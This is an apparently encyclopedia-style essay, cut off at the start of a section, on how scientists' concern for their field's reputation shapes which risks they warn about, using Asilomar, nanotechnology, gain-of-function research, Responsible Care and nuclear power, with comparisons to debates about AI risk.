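# How concern for a field's reputation shapes which risks scientists warn about, from recombinant DNA to AI

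## What researchers stand to lose when their field's reputation suffers

If the public or lawmakers stop trusting a scientific field, its researchers can lose funding and the freedom to choose their own experiments, even if they did nothing wrong. They therefore have a reason to care how dangerous their work looks to outsiders, and this can affect which risks they publicize and which they play down.

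In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA experiments, which several of them had warned about in public. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who co-chaired the meeting, said that if the recommendations were to "look self-serving", the scientists would "run the risk of having standards imposed" (quoted in Briggle's encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*). In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who campaigned for nanotechnology research, wanted to end the alarm Eric Drexler had raised about tiny machines that copy themselves. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote to Drexler. Smalley believed that such talk threatened public support for the field, according to Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.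 Drexler had already raised the same concern in the open letter that began their exchange, arguing that Smalley was exposing colleagues to "a destructive backlash" by denying the danger.

Berg's side and Drexler both engaged in risk advocacy, meaning public efforts by researchers to draw attention to a danger or to have something done about it. Smalley opposed it. All of them appealed to field reputation, the standing of a whole research field with the public, funders and lawmakers.

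When an accident, a scandal or an alarming claim damages a field's reputation, even researchers who had no part in it can lose public support, funding or freedom. This happened to virologists in 2014. That summer, US government laboratories exposed staff to anthrax and shipped samples contaminated with bird flu, and someone found forgotten smallpox virus in a cardboard box. None of these incidents involved altering a pathogen's genes, but that autumn the government paused funding for certain genetic experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, as the magazine The New Atlantis recounts in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*.

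A damaged reputation is especially dangerous for basic research, which depends on public money and has benefits that are hard for outsiders to see. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argued that taxpayers tolerate such research because they expect cures, and only as long as scientists remain credible. Biologists also risked losing their independence. Since the 1940s they had received government grants largely on the judgment of other scientists, with little interference, and Fredrickson regarded their belief in governing themselves as the central theme of the controversy over recombinant DNA.

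A field-protective motive is the wish to guard the field's reputation, funding or autonomy, as distinct from the wish to prevent harm to others. It also differs from personal ambition, which can work against the field. Some virologists told The New Atlantis in private that journals favour riskier experiments and that the pressure to publish may tempt researchers into them. A researcher who gives in gets a publication, but an accident would hurt every virologist. An employer's commercial interest also differs because it concerns one company's sales, though outsiders may find it hard to tell apart from concern for the field. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that "doomer" talk about artificial intelligence (AI) was "not helpful to the industry", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang is begging you to stop being so negative about AI*. Huang was speaking for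 an industry that buys Nvidia's chips, whereas a university researcher with no shares in any AI company could have made the same complaint solely to protect the field.

Concern for the public and the wish to protect one's field usually occur together. Paul Marks, who chaired a medical division at the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in 1973 that the hazards of the new DNA experiments worried him as much as "unreasonably gloomy predictions" of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gave humanitarian reasons for banning weapons that choose their own targets, and added that AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field". One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the idea of robots hunting people "repulsive" and also warned of a backlash against AI research, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons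 arms race* (2015). The signatories also said that a backlash would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Someone who believes that a field will save lives can defend its budget in good conscience, and that person's sincere concern for the public is nearly impossible to separate from the wish to protect the field.

### Four fields and what people feared from them

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have cut from different organisms and joined together. Berg's laboratory made the first such hybrid in 1972, and within a year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the method far easier. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues warned in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the bacterium used in these experiments also lives in the human gut and might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. They asked scientists everywhere to put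 off the riskiest experiments. The resulting moratorium (an agreed or imposed pause on a type of research) was the first voluntary one in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place, and warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. A magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002 spread the fear to a wide public. By then, many chemists and physicists with no interest in assemblers were also doing research under the name nanotechnology. Kaplan and Radin (2011) describe whose research counts as nanotechnology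 as a political question that affects funding and legislation.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Most of it is uncontroversial, but some experiments are disputed because they could make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Critics first feared that the published methods would help someone build a weapon. Later they worried increasingly that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic.

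AI researchers have argued for years about loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a 2009 panel of experts from the AAAI, their professional association, that was largely sceptical of the idea. According to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, leading laboratories and scientists have since compared the danger to nuclear war, while other experts remain doubtful. In a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

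### Inferring a motive

Historians and critics have to infer scientists' motives, and they can begin with the reasons scientists give. In the 1974 letter, Berg and colleagues gave public safety as their only reason for the pause, and admitted that they had few data on the hazards and that the pause would mean giving up worthwhile experiments. The AI researchers who wrote about autonomous weapons also named their field's reputation. But people choose their reasons to suit an audience. Scientists have cause to mention safety and leave out funding when they address the public, and may do the reverse with colleagues. Some of Berg's colleagues opposed any regulation at all, and the threat of outside rules was perhaps the argument most likely to move them. If so, historians can infer from Berg's remark about imposed standards what he expected to persuade biologists, which may not have been what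 worried him.

Private statements, where they survive, can be used to check public ones. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI appeared, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about its possible effect on the development and funding of AI research. He mentions no complaint that the paper was wrong, which makes this close to a pure example of the motive to protect a field. But the account is secondhand, and Yampolskiy, who wants readers to take AI risk more seriously, neither names nor quotes the researchers.

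Private statements can be strategic too. By 1977 Berg was calling the controversy "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator, but on television that March Berg would not say whether the warning had been worth repeating. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode from Distillations, includes both statements. Berg was fighting proposed legislation at the time, so the letter may have been the more calculated of the two, and the television answer may have been honest doubt rather than loyalty to the field. People may also hold back because they fear for their jobs. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, and 267 of them had withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). We can't tell from the number alone whether they were protecting themselves or their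 field.

Critics also look at which risks scientists leave out. The Asilomar organizers kept to accidental biohazards and set ethical questions aside. Briggle takes this as a way to keep decisions in the hands of scientists, since only they could solve a technical problem. The innocent explanation is that people discuss what they know, but it fits Asilomar imperfectly. Many molecular biologists, according to Fredrickson, had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes, and nobody at the meeting represented ecology or epidemiology. Still, every agenda omits something, so before calling an omission suspicious, a critic needs some idea of what a disinterested group would have discussed. People who distrust the scientists will tend to think such a group would have covered more.

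In principle, the best evidence comes from what scientists do when their interests change. James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and regretted it within months. The delay to research probably explains his change of mind. New data is an unlikely explanation because, as Watson complained, nobody could yet measure the hazards. But his views may have changed less than it appears, because he had pressed from the start for an early meeting that would keep the pause short.

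Berg's motives are harder to infer. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of the letter, which was never published, citing more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". The field's interests had also changed over the same four years. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Boyer, who had signed the original letter, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Either the evidence or a wish to avoid regulation would explain the draft. To tell the two apart, a historian would need a case in which only the evidence or only the interests changed.

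Commentators often infer a motive from the benefit alone. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as a sales pitch for AI's power. Huang made a similar charge against the cybersecurity industry in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He told an investors' conference that there was so much talk about the subject because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products". Either charge may be correct, but almost any claim about a technology helps somebody, and the same reasoning would make Huang's reassurance a sales pitch for Nvidia's chips.

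### Motive and truth

Even if a critic establishes the motive behind a claim, the claim may still be true. Smalley argued that enzymes work only in water and therefore cannot build steel or silicon, so an assembler relying on enzyme-like tools could not make most of what modern technology needs. A chemist can test that argument without knowing anything about Smalley's hopes for research funding.

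Whether someone gives a warning in good or bad faith does not settle whether it is correct. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on Coxon's character and work history but rejected the prediction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus distinguished Coxon's true statements from the speculative ones, and what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside Coxon's expertise.

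Most people who have to act on a scientist's claim cannot do this sorting. When the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings in 1976 on a planned genetics laboratory at Harvard, its members had to rely heavily on what scientists told them. Listeners in that position learn from a statement only to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different.

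Suppose a councillor thinks a technique has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and then hears an expert call it safe. If such experts call a technique safe 90 percent of the time when it is safe and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the councillor should raise that estimate to about 82 percent (0.45 divided by 0.55). If the wish to protect their field leads experts to call unsafe techniques safe 80 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 53 percent (0.45 divided by 0.85). The technique is no more dangerous in the second case, but the councillor has learned less about it from the expert.

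To make this correction, a listener must also know whether the motive gave the scientist a reason to reassure or to alarm. A councillor who assumed that scientists always play down the dangers of their own work would have misjudged Berg. His plan for keeping the government out was to "start high and work down," proposing strict rules first and relaxing them later.

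## When a shared reputation gives researchers a reason to warn or to stay silent

Berg proposed strict rules and Smalley tried to end an alarm, and each thought this would protect his field. Whether a field has reason to warn or to calm fears depends on how much an accident would harm it and how much a warning would. Economists and management scholars have studied the harm from accidents mostly in companies, because a fall in a share price is easier to measure than a loss of trust in scientists.

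### Why outsiders judge a whole group together

The economist Jean Tirole argued in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; final journal version 1996) that groups have reputations because outsiders have incomplete information about individual members. Outsiders know a little about each person's record and fill the gaps with what they know about the group. If they could see everything each member had done, they would judge each one separately and ignore the group. But members have a reason to behave well for the group's sake only if outsiders can see some of what individuals do.

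In Tirole's model, employers give each worker either a valuable task that a cheat could ruin or a safer, less valuable one. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when they gain by it. Employers don't always find out that a worker has cheated before. Where most workers are honest, those with no known offence get the valuable task, so workers benefit from keeping a clean record. Where cheating is common, employers distrust even workers with no known offence. Honesty then brings little benefit, so more workers cheat and the distrust is justified. Tirole showed that a single period of strong temptation can move a group permanently from the honest state to the corrupt one. Employers then distrust newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because earlier workers cheated.

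In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries, arguing that the companies in an industry share a "reputation commons", as Barnett and King (2008) recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as a fishery. Each fisherman keeps all the profit from an extra catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock. Likewise, a company that skimps on safety keeps the savings, but its competitors share the disgrace if something goes wrong.

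Outsiders sometimes punish a whole industry because they can't find the culprits. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. Investors also blame a company's rivals. One study that Barnett and King cite found that when a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

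Tirole thought a group's reputation reflected the average past conduct of its members, but in a dangerous industry the worst member may matter more. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which examines European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning it depends on whoever contributes least. If the same is true of science, a researcher cannot protect the field's reputation just by running a careful laboratory. Careless laboratories have to change too, so careful researchers have a reason to warn about them and ask for common rules.

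### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." The American public seems to have agreed. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

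The industry's American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of self-regulation (rules that researchers or companies set for themselves, often before or instead of law). Every member had to adopt ten principles and codes containing more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste. The codes prescribed procedures but let each company choose its own targets and assess its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

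Barnett and King tested whether the programme protected the industry's reputation. For 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards. Fading memories of Bhopal could have produced the same recovery, but adding the time since the disaster to the analysis explained little more.

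Accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before, and non-members benefited from this as much as members. A company could therefore stay out, avoid the expense and still enjoy the better reputation, which economists call free riding. King and Lenox found that the companies that joined tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business.

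King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved no faster than non-members, and in some of their tests more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

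The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a 69 percent reduction. This figure is much less certain than it looks, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the reduction appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joined. A different correction gave 0.66 accidents prevented instead of three.

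If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the reason may be money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention. Cutting emissions requires new equipment, and several of the pollutants had no legal limits. Concern for reputation would produce the same pattern, since an explosion makes the news and a slow release of toxic chemicals usually does not. The studies cannot separate the two explanations.

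Outside inspection was an obvious remedy, and the association made it compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that it had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

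King and Lenox noted that fishermen can save a fishery only by catching fewer fish, whereas a trade association can improve an industry's reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members do. Scientists can similarly make their research safer or persuade people that it is already safe.

### How much nuclear power lost

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators formed an institute to raise safety standards. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", using "licensee" to mean a company permitted to run a reactor. King and Lenox cite a study in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. The institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked, including fewer companies to coordinate, less competition between them and a government regulator that could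 shut down a plant.

People in other fields often cite the later history of nuclear power as a warning. Stuart Russell did so in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, to answer people who think that anyone who mentions the risks of AI must oppose AI. He argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 had "severely curtailed the growth of the nuclear industry". From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. On this view, people who want a technology's benefits should be the first to worry about its accidents.

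Nuclear power declined partly for economic reasons, not only because of accidents. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island, when the industry was already struggling to compete. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* adds that growth in demand for electricity in rich countries slowed sharply around the time of Chernobyl. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, about six times what it actually needed.

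Still, Chernobyl does seem to have done damage of its own. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the disaster slowed growth in the number of plants worldwide, mainly because democracies took longer to build them. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian takes as a sign that competing energy interests influenced policy. Countries also kept older, less safe reactors running for longer, so the backlash against nuclear power exposed the public to some of the danger that had provoked it.

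The losses lasted for decades but were not permanent. By April 2026, about 70 reactors were under construction worldwide, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called Europe's cuts to nuclear energy a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

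### A simple model of the decision to warn

Russell's argument assumes that an accident would harm the field more than a warning would. A small model, made for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates when that difference is enough to make researchers speak up, and when what is good for the field is bad for everyone else.

Let p be the chance of an accident if nobody warns, and q the lower chance if somebody does. An accident costs the field R in lost funding, freedom and goodwill, and costs everyone else H. The warning itself costs the field w, perhaps because experiments stop or funders take fright. A field that cares only about itself gains by warning when

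(p − q)R > w

Society, which includes the field, gains when

(p − q)(R + H) > w

Suppose that a warning would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 4 percent but do the field 2 units of harm, and that an accident would do outsiders 500 units of harm. If an accident would also do the field 50 units of harm, the warning spares the field 0.06 × 50 = 3 units on average. That is more than the 2 units of harm from warning, so researchers who consider only the field's interests would give the warning, which is also what the public would want.

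Now suppose the harm would be hard to trace to the field, so an accident would cost the field only 10. The warning saves the field 0.6 but still costs 2, so the field stays silent, even though society would have gained 30.6 from the warning. With these numbers, a selfish field warns only if it stands to lose more than about 33. Below that, it stays silent however many other people would be hurt, because it leaves the harm to them, H, out of its calculation.

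A field can also warn too much if other people bear most of the burden of the restriction it asks for. Suppose that an accident would do 10 units of harm to the field and 100 to outsiders, and that a warning leads to a restriction that lowers the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points. The restriction itself does 0.2 units of harm to the field and 40 to outsiders, such as patients who have to wait longer for a treatment. The field calls for the restriction because it avoids an expected 0.6 units of harm and bears only 0.2, but society as a whole avoids 6.6 units and bears 40.2.

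In these terms, Drexler and Smalley could have had the same motive and still disagreed. Drexler was worried about a large R, and Smalley about a large w.

So far we have treated the field as a single decision-maker, but individual researchers decide whether to speak, and each of N researchers bears only R/N of the field's loss. If R is 50 and there are 1,000 researchers, the warning saves each of them 0.003 on average. The researcher who gives it also suffers all the personal harm, which may include hostile colleagues and a lost grant. Unless that harm is tiny, every researcher is better off letting someone else speak.

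Defending the field has the same problem. A researcher who spends a week reassuring journalists gets a thousandth of the benefit. The wish to protect a large field should therefore lead few of its members to act publicly, except those with an unusually large stake in its future, such as the heads of big laboratories. These members are in much the same position as the large, well-known companies that joined Responsible Care.

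If warning people brings a researcher fame or a better job, and these are worth more than what the researcher loses by speaking, the researcher gains even if the warning doesn't make accidents less likely. A researcher can gain in the same way by becoming known for reassuring people.

### Four predictions

If researchers warn about risks to protect their field, we would expect them to warn most about harms that outsiders could trace to it, and to say less about damage that is slow or has many possible causes. Tirole's theory suggests, however, that other laboratories would have little to fear from an accident if outsiders could trace it to one laboratory and were sure that the others were different. The motive should therefore be strongest when the public can identify the field but cannot tell its careful members from its careless ones. The size of the accident may matter less than its strangeness.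 Barnett and King quote the psychologists Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train wreck may kill many people and cause little public disturbance, while a small incident in a recombinant DNA laboratory could have "immense social consequences" if people saw it as a sign of worse to come.

The model also predicts when researchers will warn. They should be more willing to do so early, when a pause would do little harm because few careers and no companies depend on the research. They should become more willing again after an accident elsewhere in the field has made the public less forgiving, as Bhopal did for chemical companies. They are most likely to stay silent in between, when careers and companies depend on the research and nothing has yet gone wrong. But a growing field also has more to lose from an accident, so the prediction holds only if the losses from a warning grow faster than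 the benefits. Honest researchers might warn at the same times anyway, since they know least about the hazards at the start and learn from accidents later. A better test would be an accident that damaged the field's reputation but revealed nothing new about the danger of its experiments.

If researchers are protecting their field's reputation, we would expect them to support limits on how companies, armies or amateurs use a technology more readily than limits on their own experiments, even when the two would prevent the same amount of harm. This preference would not prove the motive, because outsiders may be more dangerous than trained scientists. It would be stronger evidence if researchers rejected a rule for themselves that they had recommended for others in similar circumstances.

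The last prediction is that personal ambition, as well as loyalty to the field, affects who warns. Warnings should come disproportionately from people who gain by giving them or have little to lose, such as tenured professors, retired scientists and staff of organizations set up to study the danger. Junior researchers who need their colleagues' approval should keep quiet more often. If so, the number of warnings about a technology partly depends on how many people can give them without hurting their careers, and that number can change even if the danger doesn't.

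### What the model leaves out

The model treats R as fixed, but a warning may also reduce the damage to the field if an accident happens anyway. Barnett and King suggest that Responsible Care worked partly this way. Companies invited local people into their plants and told them about the risks, so a later accident came as less of a surprise. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that it was "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time, but that the company's openness mattered a great deal. Scientists who expected warnings to have this effect would warn more often than the model predicts.

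The model also leaves out how listeners respond. It assumes that a warning works, but people who suspect the speaker's motives may ignore it. Economists study this problem in models of biased expert advice.

The most serious omission is sincere conviction. Many scientists would warn the public of a danger because they did not want people to be hurt, and even a little of this concern can change the result. In the example where the field stayed silent, it stood to lose 10 from an accident and outsiders stood to lose 500. If its members cared about losses to outsiders only a twentieth as much as about their own, they would count the accident as a loss of 35 instead of 10. The warning would then be worth 2.1 to them, and they would give it.

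Even researchers who care about everyone equally may stay silent if they think the danger is small. Someone who believed that a warning would cut the chance of an accident from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent would expect it to save society only 1.53, less than the warning would cost. Silence about a serious danger is therefore more likely to come from a low estimate of the risk than from complete indifference to other people. The wish to protect the field may still have shaped that estimate, since people tend to believe what suits them. A scientist persuaded in this way that an experiment is safe will say so sincerely and feel no conflict between the field's interests and the public's.

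## Warning early and limiting the agenda: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

The first person to object to a recombinant DNA experiment could do so without risking his own career. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to protest. Pollack later said he was free to worry because he did not need the new methods himself. If he had been using them, he said, he would probably have found a reason not to worry, because "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work". Grace (2015) reprints the remark in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that draws heavily on Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy,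 *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Mertz gave up what she considered a good thesis project. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces her unease partly to an MIT course on the uses and abuses of genetics. No legislator had taken an interest and the public had not heard of the experiment, so concern for the field's reputation explains little here. Mertz did not want to be responsible for a disaster, however unlikely, and Berg could not convince himself that the chance of one was zero.

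At a smaller meeting that Berg organized at Asilomar in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay a cure for cancer. If five or ten people died, he said, that might be "a small price" for the lives saved. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no part in the research, and that the National Cancer Institute should either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. Fredrickson reports that many of the scientists were growing alarmed that research budgets might not cover the safety measures.

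That June, Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting of specialists, how he and Cohen had joined DNA from two sources and grown it in bacteria. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. They also voted to publish the request in *Science*, but by a smaller majority, according to Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) who chaired the conference with Dieter Söll. Some biologists were evidently more willing to raise the danger with the Academy than in public.

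Others would not raise the risk at all without data. Later in 1973 Cohen and Boyer added a sentence to a paper saying that researchers should consider the potential biohazards of experiments like theirs. A reviewer called the sentence "ridiculous" because they had no information about any dangers, and Cohen and Boyer took it out.

### A pause that colleagues would accept

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments, and the group agreed. Its July letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called for a halt to experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins. It also asked scientists not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. It asked researchers only to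 weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

The milder request was partly tactical. Baltimore, one of the signatories, explained afterwards that the case against the animal DNA experiments was vaguer and more convoluted, and that the group would have had "much more difficulty getting the statement accepted" by other biologists if it had taken a strong line on them. The signatories weakened their warning because they expected colleagues to resist it, and nobody reading the letter in 1974 could have told by how much. The tactic worked. Many scientists protested, but by every account they all observed the moratorium.

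The previous section's model predicts that a field's scientists will warn early, before careers and companies depend on the research. The letter only just fits that prediction. A few weeks before it appeared, the *New York Times* described how bacteria carrying animal genes might produce insulin. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, noticed the article, and in November 1974, with the moratorium still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. According to Yi, Berg knew about the university's plans before the Asilomar meeting and had reservations about patenting academic work.

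### What the organizers left out

Berg chose whom to invite to Asilomar. About 90 of the scientists were American and about 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The Watergate scandal was fresh, and Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist who helped organize the meeting, recalled that "everybody was worried about a cover-up".

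Baltimore opened the conference on 24 February 1975 by telling the participants that they would not discuss human genetic engineering or the use of the technique in weapons. According to Krimsky, he thought the first subject involved so many values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. The organizing committee had knowingly left both subjects out. One of its members, Richard Roblin, had written about human gene therapy in *Science*, and Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics.

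The organizers have given several reasons for limiting the agenda. Berg told Grace that they had no control over germ warfare and could say little useful about it. Baltimore said that they felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else. In 1995 Berg and Singer added that time had been short and that the applications were too speculative and remote. The last reason is only partly convincing, because the hazards that the conference did discuss were also speculative. The 1974 letter had described them as "potential rather than demonstrated". But they were not remote, because several laboratories were ready to start the experiments.

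Commercial use got slightly more attention. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle took part in the conference. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the technique would have significant practical uses and warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring serious problems. The conference did not try to solve these problems, and Krimsky counts commercial applications among the subjects it set aside.

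Krimsky, like Briggle, suspects that the organizers also wanted to keep control. They could have asked professional associations to nominate experts in infectious disease, or invited environmental groups and specialists in occupational health, but that would have carried "the risk of losing control of the issues", which he calls their chief concern. Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer. Berg points to later conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people argued about when life begins and reached no agreement. Both accounts may be true, since a narrow agenda makes agreement easier and keeps other people out.

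The omission of weapons is harder to explain by self-interest. Condemning military use would have been an obvious way for biologists to look responsible with little sacrifice, since a ban would have restricted armies and left most laboratories alone. One of the conference's working groups did write that military applications were perhaps the greatest potential hazard, and it called for a treaty to prohibit them. After the meeting, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered the new technique. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

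Five Soviet scientists attended, all from research institutes in Moscow. In the closing minutes, one of them told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens, and had worked on making microbes more transmissible and more resistant to drugs and vaccines. The list of participants gives only the delegates' institutes, so it does not establish whether any of them worked on the secret programme or knew of it. The accidents discussed at Asilomar never happened, but a government did pursue the misuse that the organizers had excluded from discussion. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that the conference should have been thinking about intentional abuse. Baltimore is less troubled, because he believes that natural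 pathogens still make more promising weapons than engineered ones.

### The lawyers' evening and the vote

By the third day three working groups had proposed rules, and many participants disliked them. Watson called for an end to the moratorium. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Participants also judged their own experiments more leniently than other people's. Berg remembered that everybody wanted to "draw a circle around their work" and have the others restricted. This fits the previous section's prediction that a field would prefer limits on outsiders to limits on itself, though at Asilomar the outsiders were other specialties within the same field.

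A panel of lawyers spoke that evening, which Berg called the turning point of the meeting. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the programme, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory safety. Dworkin recalled that this was elementary to any lawyer but "novel, shocking and frightening" to the scientists. Roblin thought the session made some of them willing to accept some regulation, provided it came from the NIH, which funded their research, rather than from an unfamiliar part of the government.

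This is the best evidence that self-protection influenced the outcome, because several people who were there describe the same change and give the same cause. Self-protection made the scientists more cautious. Those who had been inclined to say the risk was minor now accepted that they could not leave without recommending something. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who took part, found this motive distasteful. If an experiment gives somebody cancer, he said, the point is not that you will have to pay them a million dollars.

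The organizers spent the night writing a statement. They had agreed not to allow a vote, one of them admitted, "because we thought we would be voted down". The next morning Brenner forced a vote anyway on whether work should resume with safeguards, and the proposal passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people opposed the statement in the final vote, among them Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something whose wording he had not seen.

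Outsiders would have concluded from this vote that nearly all the experts agreed, but it may have overstated their agreement. Cohen later said that people with contrary views "were afraid to say so". Richard Novick, who had chaired the working group on bacteria, wanted the organizers to publish its long report in full because he thought their summary did not do justice to the science. They refused because they worried that people would mistake the full report for a minority report. Krimsky connects the refusal with Baltimore's warning that others would decide the issue if scientists could not agree. A field that wants to keep regulators away has good reason to hide its disagreements, even when they are what the public most needs to know about.

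### Containment and the NIH guidelines

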